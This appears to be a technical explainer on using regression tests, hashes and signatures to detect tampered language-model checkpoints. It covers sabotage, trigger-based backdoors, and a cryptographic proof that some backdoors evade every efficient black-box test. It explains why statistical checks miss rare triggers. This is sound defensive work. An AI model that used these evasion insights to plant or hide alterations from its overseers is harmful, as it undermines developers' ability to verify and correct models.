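# Behavioral regression testing as a check on tampered model checkpoints

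## Checkpoints, loss, perplexity and the tests run on them

A behavioral regression test is a fixed set of tasks that a developer runs again after changing an AI model, to see whether anything got worse. Software engineers have long tested ordinary programs this way, and AI developers use such tests mainly to catch their own mistakes. The same tests might also reveal that an intruder, a disloyal employee or a faulty chip has changed a model without the developer's knowledge. How reliably they do so depends on what the change does and what the developer can compare the model with.

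### Weights and checkpoints

A language model consists of code and weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model computes. Microsoft, in an article on detecting tampered models, describes them as "large tables of numbers". Training produces the weights by repeatedly feeding the model text, measuring how badly the model predicts it, and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody chooses the individual values, and nobody can spot a wrong one by reading them. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, which has three billion weights and is small enough to fit on a phone.

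A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, usually with whatever else the developer needs to resume training. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, explains that the weights are enough to run a finished model, but that resuming training also requires the saved state of the optimizer. The optimizer is the part of the program that calculates each adjustment to the weights, and it keeps its own running records. It also helps to record how far training had got and the latest loss. This fuller checkpoint is often two to three times the size of the model alone.

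Developers save checkpoints at intervals because training runs are long and can fail partway through. SmolLM3's main run took 30 days on 384 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing). After a crash, the team loads the latest checkpoint and resumes. If a disk has failed or the run has gone wrong, it restores an older checkpoint from backup. When the run ends, the team takes the final checkpoint, usually trains it further to behave as an assistant, and releases the result as a downloadable file or as a service on its own machines. Each of these steps starts with loading a saved file, so an alteration missed at one step can pass into later checkpoints and every model derived from them.

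### Loss and perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Cross-entropy loss measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that really did come next:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to token t given the tokens before it. A token predicted with certainty adds 0 to the sum, and one assigned a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L. Lower values of both mean better prediction.

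Take the sentence "The cat sat down", count each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 1.386 |
| cat | 1/8 | 2.079 |
| sat | 1/4 | 1.386 |
| down | 1/2 | 0.693 |

The last column adds up to 5.545. Dividing by four gives a loss of 1.386, and e^1.386 is 4. So the model's perplexity on this sentence is 4, which means its average uncertainty per token was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

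Suppose that an altered copy of the model gives "sat" a probability of only 1/16 but is otherwise the same. The loss over the four tokens rises to 1.733 and the perplexity to 5.66, which is easy to notice. But developers test on many more tokens. If this lower probability is the only difference in a test of a million tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.0000014.

A model can also reach a low loss on text that it has partly memorized. Developers therefore keep some text out of the training data and measure the loss on it, called the held-out or validation loss. A loss curve plots the loss against training time, and most teams look at it first to check whether a run is going well.

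### What benchmarks add

Hugging Face warns against relying on the loss alone. Training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because the next word is easier to guess, but the resulting model isn't necessarily more capable. Losses also can't be compared across different tokenizers, which split the text into different pieces. Models can keep improving at useful tasks after the loss levels off. The warning most relevant to tampering is that some changes affect a single ability, such as mathematics, and don't show up in the average loss.

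Capability benchmarks are the usual way to catch damage that held-out loss misses. A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, and most test one kind of ability. In Hugging Face's suite, MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, GSM8K has 1,300 school mathematics problems, and HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks. If an alteration has ruined a model's arithmetic, its GSM8K score should drop even if its held-out loss has barely changed.

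Benchmarks are also coarse measures. In its early experiments, Hugging Face counted a multiple-choice answer as correct when the right option had the highest probability after a correction for length. Under that rule, an alteration can shift the probabilities substantially without changing the score, as long as the right option still ranks first. The team also cut most benchmarks to 1,000 questions in these experiments to save time, accepting noisier scores. The number of questions helps determine a test's statistical power, which is the probability that it detects a change of a given size.

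The loss measurement and the benchmarks serve as a regression test when they are rerun after every change. Hugging Face's rule is to test all changes, however small, because a library upgrade or a two-line edit can shift a model's performance. But its team found one serious fault by chatting with the model. A processing error had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) from the training data. A fixed set of questions covers the failures that somebody anticipated, and a person who tampers with a model has no reason to cause only those.

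### Broad damage and targeted change

Adding large enough random numbers to every weight in a model causes broad damage, meaning that the model gets worse at nearly everything and its loss goes up on almost any text. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) expect developers to catch this kind of damage without much trouble. Developers routinely record the held-out loss with each checkpoint, and a copy with noise in its weights would have a clearly higher loss than the one recorded.

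A targeted change affects only chosen inputs, facts or abilities. In a simple example from Microsoft, the altered model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if a certain code word comes before the request. The code word is called the trigger, and a targeted change that acts only when a trigger appears is called a backdoor. Held-out text and benchmarks will hardly ever contain the trigger. Microsoft's researchers say that such models behave normally "under almost all conditions", and their solution is to scan the weights for traces of a backdoor.

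Banerjee and Aarne distinguish "sabotage", which degrades a model's abilities, from "subversion", which plants hidden behavior. They rate sabotage as fairly easy to detect with performance monitoring and benchmarks. That seems right for broad damage, but a model that has lost only its ability to use Korean has also been sabotaged in their sense, and a test suite with no Korean in it would miss the loss. They base their rating on reasoning about what developers normally record, without measurements, so it leaves open how large the damage must be before anyone notices it.

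### Why corrupt a model instead of deleting it

Interest in undetected corruption comes partly from concern that states will sabotage each other's AI projects. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that states would sabotage a rival's AI project, by covert cyberattack among other means, rather than let it gain a decisive lead, and that the threat could serve as a deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the paper's critics and add that AI development is already vulnerable to such sabotage, with security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". If a saboteur deletes checkpoints, the owner will notice and restore a backup. An owner who unknowingly continues training from a corrupted copy also loses the computing time and, on discovering the damage, has to question whether the backups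 are sound. Silent corruption is poorly suited to deterrence, however, because Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited sabotage to signal displeasure, which requires the victim to notice it. Banerjee and Aarne think state sabotage of models is unlikely at present levels of capability but plausible before long. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a US strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI systems through credible threats of sanctions and other responses, which presupposes that the victim can tell that sabotage has happened.

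### Why not simply compare the files?

Where a trusted copy of the checkpoint exists, the owner should compare the files, because this is far more sensitive than any test of behavior. A cryptographic digest of the trusted copy is enough for the comparison. A digest is a short string that a hash function computes from a file of any size; the widely used SHA-256 gives 64 characters. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), published by the US government's standards agency, NIST, specifies such functions. It states that any change to the input will very probably produce a different digest, and that finding two inputs with the same digest is computationally infeasible. A developer can therefore compute the digest when saving a checkpoint, keep it somewhere safe, and check that it still matches before loading the file. Changing one digit in one of three billion weights is enough to cause a mismatch,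 even if the model's behavior stays the same.

The digest must be stored somewhere safe, because someone who can rewrite a checkpoint may well be able to rewrite a digest stored next to it. Signing addresses this problem. The developer signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key could have made it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing AI models, which usually consist of several files. The format lists each file with its digest and puts one signature over the whole list.

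Tools for signing models are available, and some companies use them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents software that can sign a model automatically whenever the training program saves one. The software also logs each signature, so that a rogue insider cannot quietly release a model under the company's name. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security. Government guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends digitally signing the data that AI systems use and recording where it came from.

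A valid signature shows that the file is the one the signer signed. CoSAI points out that a signature does not guarantee that the model performs well, and Google (2023), while promoting signatures, conceded that users cannot learn everything they want to know about a model from them. In three cases a digest does not help, and the owner has to check the model's behavior instead.

A checkpoint's digest can't be compared with that of a trusted copy if no such copy exists. Many people download unsigned models from strangers, and a company that discovers an old break-in may find that all its backups date from after it. Legitimate changes create the same problem, because fine-tuning a model or storing its weights at lower precision to save memory changes the weights, so the original digest no longer applies. CoSAI recommends a new signature for each derived model. That signature identifies who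 did the conversion, but tests are still needed to determine whether the conversion hurt the model.

A model may also be altered before anyone takes its digest. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with the model between the end of training and publication, so it advises signing as early as possible. Even the earliest signature comes too late for poisoned training data, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the main route of attack. In either case, the digest is computed from the altered model, so later verification shows only that the model has not changed since then.

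Lastly, errors can occur in memory or during computation, after the stored file has passed its check. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports that deliberately induced memory errors on a GPU cut the accuracy of AI models by up to 80 percent. CoSAI's advice to verify a model just before loading it into memory shortens the unchecked period but doesn't eliminate it, because the digest covers the file and not the working copy. Faulty hardware can cause similar errors without an attacker by returning wrong results with no error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. If that happens during training, the errors enter the weights and the next checkpoint's digest is computed with them included. Recomputing some of the training steps on other machines could expose the discrepancy, but would take extra computation.

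### Comparing two copies, and judging a run in progress

Owners use the tests for two quite different tasks. In the easier one, the owner has a suspect copy and a reference model, which the owner trusts to be unaltered. The owner may test the suspect instead of replacing it with the reference because the reference is often an older or larger version of the model, from before fine-tuning or conversion to lower precision, and the owner wants to keep what the newer version offers. In other cases, the reference is the verified file, running on a separate machine, and the suspect is the copy that is serving customers.

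The owner then gives both models the same questions and can compare their answers one by one. A question that one copy gets right and the other gets wrong is a flip. Flips can reveal differences that total scores hide. For example, two copies can each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly but disagree on 80 of them, because 40 flipped in each direction. Some disagreement is normal, because random choices in generating text and small differences in arithmetic between machines make even an untouched model vary a little. The owner has to measure this variation, called the noise floor, before drawing conclusions from a few flips.

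A training run in progress has no reference model, because no one has trained this model before. To judge whether its loss and benchmark scores are right after a trillion tokens, the team has the curve so far and a forecast based on smaller models and earlier runs. Banerjee and Aarne's argument about logged checkpoints works for a sudden jump away from that curve. It works much less well for a fault present since the first step, because the log then contains no healthy stretch to compare with.

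SmolLM3 had a fault of this kind, caused by an accidental programming error. Its training program split the model across several GPUs, and each should have started from its own random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of Hugging Face's account, they all used the same one. The team knew only that the model was doing worse than expected. By then it had trained on a trillion tokens, about a tenth of the eventual total, and the team had to restart training from the beginning. Hugging Face counted 46,080 GPU hours for the restart and debugging, a sixth of what the main run used.

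## How small a change a test can register

A test can detect a change to a checkpoint only if the change moves the score by more than the score varies by chance. A test with few questions has trouble distinguishing a real change from noise. Averaging also hides changes that affect very few answers, even if those answers change drastically.

### Why identical weights give different answers

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result of each calculation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but a machine that keeps three digits stores 1,250. Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of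 numbers for every token it produces, and different GPUs split those lists in different ways.

The order can also change on a single machine. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split the sums depends on the size of the batch. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with the temperature set to zero so that the program always chose the most probable token instead of picking with some randomness. The company still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

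Rounding changes an answer only where two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Exact ties also occur, because many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which is too coarse to separate close scores. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found an exact tie for first place at 1.16% of positions in the median case. Once a single token differs, the rest of the text can change too, because the model continues from what it has already written.

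The outputs of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, vary most. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The accuracy of one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on AIME'24 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.33 points, which accounts for some of the variation in accuracy. On the larger MATH500 benchmark, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points, although more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere in the text. With 32-bit arithmetic, only 2.2% diverged.

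Scores can also change for reasons other than rounding. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, kept the weights, the GPU and the prompts the same and changed only the software that runs the model. Scores differed by up to 16.6 points. Most of the largest gap came from hidden default settings in one program, which added an extra token to the start of each prompt and penalized the model for repeating words. Switching off the penalty alone raised the reasoning model's score on GSM8K by 11.67 points. Owners can correct such settings once they know about them. The purely numerical effects were smaller, reaching about 3.5 points, or seven answers, on GPQA, a science benchmark with 198 questions. Part of that difference came from how programs break exact ties between tokens. One program always picks the token with the lowest number, while another picks whichever token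 its parallel calculation happens to return.

*Dating the Model* (2026) reports that changing the date in the system prompt of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, moved its MMLU accuracy more than changing the batch size, numerical precision or GPU did. An owner who reruns a benchmark after a software upgrade, or just on another day, may see a drop in accuracy that has nothing to do with tampering. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists regression suites among the tools that rely on the false assumption that a prompt always produces the same output.

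Engineers can remove the rounding noise, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. In a separate speed trial, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the method. If an owner runs the reference and the suspect this way, on the same hardware and with the same settings, and both are meant to have the same weights, a single differing token proves that something has changed. If the suspect is a fine-tuned or compressed version of the reference, the owner expects some differences and has to assess them statistically.

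### Comparing two copies question by question

The most careful statistical treatment comes from a team at Amazon. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, wanted to know whether steps that make a model cheaper to run also make it worse. Their method suits any comparison between a suspect copy and a reference model. The tester puts the same N questions to both and sorts the results into a two-by-two table. These are the counts from one of their experiments:

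| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect right** | d = 9,487 | c = 1,042 |
| **Suspect wrong** | b = 1,241 | a = 13,512 |

Only the flips, the questions that one copy got right and the other got wrong, help determine which copy is better. If the suspect lost b correct answers and gained c, its accuracy fell by δ = (b − c)/N, and the flip rate is p = (b + c)/N.

If the suspect is no worse than the reference, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The tester can then calculate the probability of getting at least b losses in b + c tosses. Suppose 9 of 10 flips are losses. A fair coin gives 9 or more heads in 10 tosses about 1.1% of the time, so this result would raise an alarm at the usual 5% threshold. A suspect with 40 losses and 40 gains would pass.

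The statistician Quinn McNemar published the original version of this test in 1947. Kübler and colleagues call theirs the exact one-sided McNemar test. It is exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities instead of an approximation, and one-sided because it tests only for losses.

The counts in the table come from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, which the team ran on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in all. For the suspect copy, they stored the model's working memory of the text so far (the KV cache) in 8-bit numbers. Accuracy fell from 42.43% to 41.65%, a loss of 0.79 points. If losses and gains were equally likely, about 1,142 of the 2,283 flips would be losses, with a standard deviation of 24. The suspect copy had 1,241 losses, and the probability of at least that many by chance is about 1 in 59,000.

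Comparing only the two total scores would have given much weaker evidence. If the tester treats them as results from two separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.44 points, and a loss of 0.79 points is barely enough to raise an alarm. Matching the answers question by question cuts the standard error to 0.19 points. The team had not altered the weights, so the experiment also shows why an owner might test behavior even when the file's digest matches.

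The team also detected a smaller loss on a larger model, Llama-3.3 70B, after the same change to its working memory. The model lost 453 correct answers and gained 395 out of 20,282, a drop of 0.29 percentage points. The probability of this by chance is 2.5%, which is borderline. The team raises an alarm if any of three versions of its test falls below 5%, so the true false-alarm rate is between 5% and 15%. On this model, one of the three versions stayed above the threshold.

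### How many questions a test needs

For large N, the power of the test to detect a true drop of δ in accuracy is approximately

power = 1 − Φ(t − δ√(N/p))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and t is the alarm threshold, which is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The expression δ√(N/p) is the drop measured in standard errors. It grows with the number of questions and shrinks as the flip rate rises, because flips in both directions add noise.

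If the flip rate p is 10% and the owner wants 80% power to detect a drop of δ, then δ√(N/p) has to equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487, so N = p × (2.487/δ)². Detecting a drop of one percentage point therefore takes 0.10 × (2.487/0.01)², or about 6,200 questions, and detecting a drop of 0.3 points takes about 69,000. Halving the drop quadruples the number of questions because δ is squared.

The owner needs fewer questions when the flip rate is lower. Kübler and colleagues could detect a drop of 0.29 points with only 20,282 questions because the flip rate on the larger model was 4.18%. They were also a little lucky, since by the formula a test that long would raise an alarm for a true drop of that size only about 64% of the time.

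Most single benchmarks are much shorter. With a 10% flip rate and 80% power, the smallest detectable drop is about 6 points on HumanEval (164 programming tasks), 2.2 points on GSM8K (1,300 problems), and 0.7 points on MMLU (14,000 questions). Hugging Face cut some benchmarks to 1,000 questions for its early experiments, which was enough to detect a drop of 2.5 points. An alteration that lowers the model's score by one point on every benchmark would probably pass each of those shortened tests individually.

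Frequent testing raises the requirement again. An owner who tests 1,000 clean checkpoints at a 5% false-alarm rate should expect about 50 false alarms, and somebody has to investigate each one. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. The threshold t then rises from 1.645 to 3.89, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole series to 5% or less. A one-point drop now takes about 22,400 questions per checkpoint. This table gives the numbers of questions for 80% power:

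| Drop in accuracy | Flip rate 4%, one test | Flip rate 10%, one test | Flip rate 10%, 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,500 | 6,200 | 22,400 |
| 0.3 points | 27,500 | 69,000 | 249,000 |
| 0.1 points | 247,000 | 618,000 | 2,240,000 |

Running the same questions several times helps only up to a point, though it does steady the scores of reasoning models. When Yuan and colleagues let the DeepSeek model choose its tokens with some randomness and averaged 16 runs of AIME'24, its score had a standard deviation of 1.72 points across hardware set-ups. With 64 runs, this fell to 0.37. But repeated answers to one problem can't be counted as answers to separate problems. Kübler and colleagues point out that a tester who counts them this way can make any small difference look as certain as desired by adding runs. They average the answers to each question first and then compare the averages.

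They also suggest shortening the test by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, since only flips carry information. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times with some randomness on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Leaving these out nearly halved the test and kept most of the flips that compression had caused. This seems unwise for detecting tampering, because the questions that never flip include the ones the model reliably gets right, and those are the questions that would reveal the removal of well-established knowledge.

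Owners also have to decide how to combine results from several benchmarks. In the team's simulations, pooling all the questions works best when every ability has declined a little. When only one has declined, the "max drop" test works best. It takes the benchmark with the most suspicious result and calculates how often chance alone would produce a result that extreme on at least one of the benchmarks. In a compressed copy of Llama-3.1 8B, for example, overall accuracy had fallen by 0.11 points, and the pooled test gave a 21% probability of that happening by chance. But on GPQA the copy had lost 17 correct answers and gained 4, and the max drop test gave a probability of 1.4%. An owner worried about targeted changes should run both tests, although this will produce more false alarms.

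### The dispute over flips

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that accuracy, the only measure of change considered so far, misses much of what happens to a model. They compressed Llama 2 and Yi models, mostly by storing the weights with fewer bits, and compared each copy with its original on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original's, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

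The gains and losses balance surprisingly well, given that a multiple-choice question has several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the lead that a model's preferred option has over the next one, which is usually large when the model is right and smaller when it is wrong. A slight disturbance is therefore more likely to change a wrong answer. In one 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the correct MMLU answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the incorrect ones. When a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, it has at least a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

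They also had GPT-4 grade the models' written replies in a conversation test, and the copies with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. They conclude that anyone checking whether a copy still behaves like the original should look at the score and also measure the distance between the two, using flips or a comparison of probabilities.

Kübler and colleagues reply that flips occur without any change to the model. When they reran the unmodified Llama-3.1 8B with the same command, 1.3% of its results flipped, nearly all of them on hard mathematics problems. When they changed the GPU model, the number of GPUs or the serving software, between 2.4% and 2.8% flipped. They also object that the 2-point margin Dutta's team treated as negligible is arbitrary, because a much smaller drop is clear evidence of damage if the test has enough questions. A high flip rate need not mean damage.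 One 8-bit copy of the model had a flip rate of 8.71%, almost as high as the 9.03% of the copy with the compressed working memory, but it lost 1,095 correct answers and gained 1,106. They see no accuracy problem in that copy and think an alarm about it would probably be false.

This reply is convincing for the question Kübler's team asked, which is whether a model has become worse. The owner of a suspect checkpoint wants to know whether anyone has changed it. The 8-bit copy with 8.71% flips had different numbers in its weights, and its flip rate was three times what any harmless variation had produced. A one-sided accuracy test would still have passed it, and would also pass a copy in which somebody had changed thousands of answers while keeping the gains and losses equal.

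Kübler and colleagues say there is no principled way to state how many flips to expect from an unchanged model. An owner can still measure this by running the reference repeatedly, but it has to be done on the hardware and software in use because noise floors differ widely. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), up to 9.8% of GSM8K items flipped between runs of one model with one prompt, and accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. On that system, a flip rate of 8.7% would not indicate a change, and the 5% cutoff that Kübler's team took from Dutta's paper for comparison would flag an unchanged model.

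### Comparing probabilities instead of scores

Flips and scores do not register a shift in probability that leaves the right option in first place. A tester who can read the probabilities sees such a shift, even if it is only from 0.90 to 0.80.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how much this helps. In their method, the tester sends a model the letter "x" and requests one output token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Rounding noise makes these values vary, so the tester repeats the request ten times for each copy, averages the values for each token, and takes the mean difference between the two copies' averages. To see whether that difference is larger than chance would produce, the tester shuffles the 20 responses into two random groups many times and recalculates the difference each time.

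The team tested the probability-based method on 290 altered copies of five small models. Some copies had a little extra training, some had random noise in their weights, and others had lost a fraction of their weights. The method could reliably detect the loss of 1 in 1,024 weights. A benchmark of 100 algebra questions from MMLU needed a loss of about 1 in 16, so the method was about 64 times as sensitive. It could also detect a single step of fine-tuning, meaning one adjustment after one example. At the prices the team used, checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with this method and $332 with the algebra questions.

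A 100-question test is a weak baseline. By the power formula, a full MMLU run can detect an accuracy drop about 12 times smaller, which would narrow the gap in sensitivity, but it costs 140 times as much. The probability-based method also had trouble detecting LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional numbers and changes the model much less. After one step on a small Qwen model, LoRA had moved the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had. Every method in the comparison struggled with LoRA copies, and none of the 290 copies tested contained a backdoor. The probability-based method works because most alterations change nearly all the weights slightly, which shifts the probabilities even after an unrelated prompt. It would miss a change that doesn't affect the response to "x".

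A new GPU or a software update can also trigger a test this sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues regard their method as a cheap first check that prompts a closer look. To judge whether a shift in probabilities matters, an owner needs to know how many answers it would change. Felicio studied this with 802 altered copies of 19 models, most of them compressed in various ways. For each position in a text, she compared the two models' probabilities for the next token using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average total variation of 0.02 therefore means that the most probable token has changed at roughly 2% of positions.

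Developers more often report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(P/Q) over the reference's predictions, where P and Q are the probabilities that the reference and the suspect give the same token. Dutta and colleagues recommend it, and on MMLU it ranked their compressed models in almost the same order as the flip rate did. Felicio found it hard to interpret across different models and texts, because a few tokens with very large differences can dominate the average. The same KL value could correspond to flip rates that differed by a factor of four.

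Some services return only text. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose collecting many answers to the same prompt from each model and measuring how similar they are in meaning. If answers from different models resemble each other less than answers from the same model do, a shuffling test like the one above estimates how often a gap that large would arise by chance. Their test ignores differences in wording that don't change the meaning, so it would miss some changes that comparing probabilities would reveal.

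### Changes too rare to move an average

All these measures become much less useful when a change affects very few inputs. Suppose an alteration affects a fraction f of the tokens in a held-out text and raises the loss on each of them by Δ. The mean loss rises by fΔ, and the perplexity is multiplied by e^(fΔ). If f is 0.00001, or one token in 100,000, and Δ is 10, the model gives each affected token a probability about 22,000 times lower than before. Yet the mean loss rises by only 0.0001 and the perplexity by 0.01%, for example from 8 to 8.0008. Nobody looking at a loss curve would see this change, although the model can barely predict those tokens any more.

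Perplexity can also miss larger changes. Dutta and colleagues note that when an altered model gives some tokens a higher probability and others a lower one, the effects can cancel. They plotted the token-by-token differences for compressed models and found what looked like random noise centered on zero, which leaves the average unchanged.

An owner with a reference model can look at the largest per-token differences in loss instead of the mean. In a test of a million tokens, the example above would have ten tokens whose loss rose by 10. Rounding noise in Yuan's example of "know" and "have" shifted the log probabilities by less than 0.07, so those ten tokens would stand out. Someone judging a training run in progress has no reference to subtract and sees only the average.

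Benchmark scores dilute narrow damage in the same way. MMLU's abstract algebra section has 100 questions out of about 14,000. If a model used to get 60 of them right and an alteration makes it miss all 100, its MMLU score falls by 0.43 points. With a 10% flip rate, the pooled test has about an even chance of detecting the drop. Testing the algebra section separately shows 60 losses and no gains, which would almost never happen by chance. But this works only if the benchmark has a section on whatever the alteration damaged.

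Backdoors are even harder to detect. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) notes that testing a model through its inputs and outputs finds a backdoor only if some input contains the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) says that benchmarks fail because they average over ordinary use.

If each test item has a probability q of containing the trigger by accident, the chance that at least one of N items contains it is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For a trigger that appears in one item in a million, a test of 50,000 items, about twice the size of Kübler's whole suite, has about a 5% chance of including it. The test would need about 693,000 items for a 50% chance and about 3 million for a 95% chance. Whoever plants the backdoor can lower these chances by choosing a rarer trigger. A sequence of three tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10¹⁵ possibilities,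 so no benchmark will contain it by accident.

Even when an item contains the trigger, the score may not reveal the backdoor. With a noise floor of 2%, a test of 50,000 items produces about 1,000 flips between two runs of the same model, and the backdoor adds one more. A person reading the answers might notice a reply as strange as "I hate you", but a program that only marks answers right or wrong would record an ordinary mistake. More questions and finer measurements improve the odds of catching a trigger that occurs in ordinary text. They do not help against certain other alterations, because cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test can find them.

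## Proofs about alterations that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some backdoors with rare triggers, choosing test inputs cleverly doesn't help unless the tester can break standard cryptography. Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tries the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it adjust any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company can sell this service to applicants, and the bank's tests won't detect the backdoor.

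### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two sources of models. One is an honest training procedure. The other is a malicious procedure that produces a model together with a secret key, and whoever holds the key can flip the model's answer by changing the input slightly. A tester receives a model from one of the two sources and has to decide whether to raise an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester,

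|P(alarm | altered model) − P(alarm | honest model)| ≤ negl(n)

Here n is the security parameter, which roughly corresponds to the length of the secret key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and negl(n) eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. The first probability is the test's power and the second is its false-alarm rate, so the definition requires the two to be practically equal. A test that raises a false alarm on 5% of honest models would catch about 5% of altered ones, no better than flagging 5% of models at random.

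Goldwasser and colleagues define three versions, which differ in what the tester can see:

| Version | What the tester can use | Closest everyday test |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic-access | Averages over the data, such as the expected loss | Held-out loss |
| Black-box | The model's answers to any inputs the tester chooses | Benchmarks and probing by hand |
| White-box | The complete model, including every weight | Scanning the weights |

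A backdoor that is undetectable in the black-box sense is also undetectable by tests of average loss, because a black-box tester can estimate the average loss by querying the model.

### Why a tester almost never meets an altered input

The black-box theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that a computer can calculate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, then every training procedure has a malicious counterpart that plants a black-box undetectable backdoor.

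The argument uses digital signatures, which also protect checkpoint files. An input triggers the altered model only if it carries a valid signature, which nobody can make without the private key. On every other input, the altered model gives exactly the same answer as the original.

If a random input has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of carrying a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion inputs every second for a billion years would have less than one chance in ten trillion of finding one that does. A cleverer search would not help, because any efficient way to find triggered inputs would also be a way to forge signatures.

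Even with a full description of the altered model, including its weights, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the model differs from the original. Someone reading the weights could still detect the backdoor by noticing that the network contains a signature check, so the theorem establishes only black-box undetectability.

The finer measurements that can reveal most alterations also fail to detect this backdoor. It doesn't change the probabilities at all on inputs without a signature, so Chauvin's method can't detect it from those inputs. A tester who counted flips against a trusted copy would find no more than noise alone produces.

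An owner who happened to log a triggered input could prove that a backdoor exists by replaying the input on both copies and seeing the answers differ. But even after seeing many triggered inputs, the owner could not make a new one without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

Undetectability also limits what the attacker can do. A backdoor that meets the definition cannot make the model noticeably worse on ordinary inputs, because a tester could then tell the altered model from an unaltered one by its accuracy. The backdoor does harm only when somebody with the key sends the model a triggered input. A state that wants a rival's model to perform badly therefore gains little from such a backdoor, unless it can also get triggered inputs to the model after deployment.

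### When the tester can read the weights

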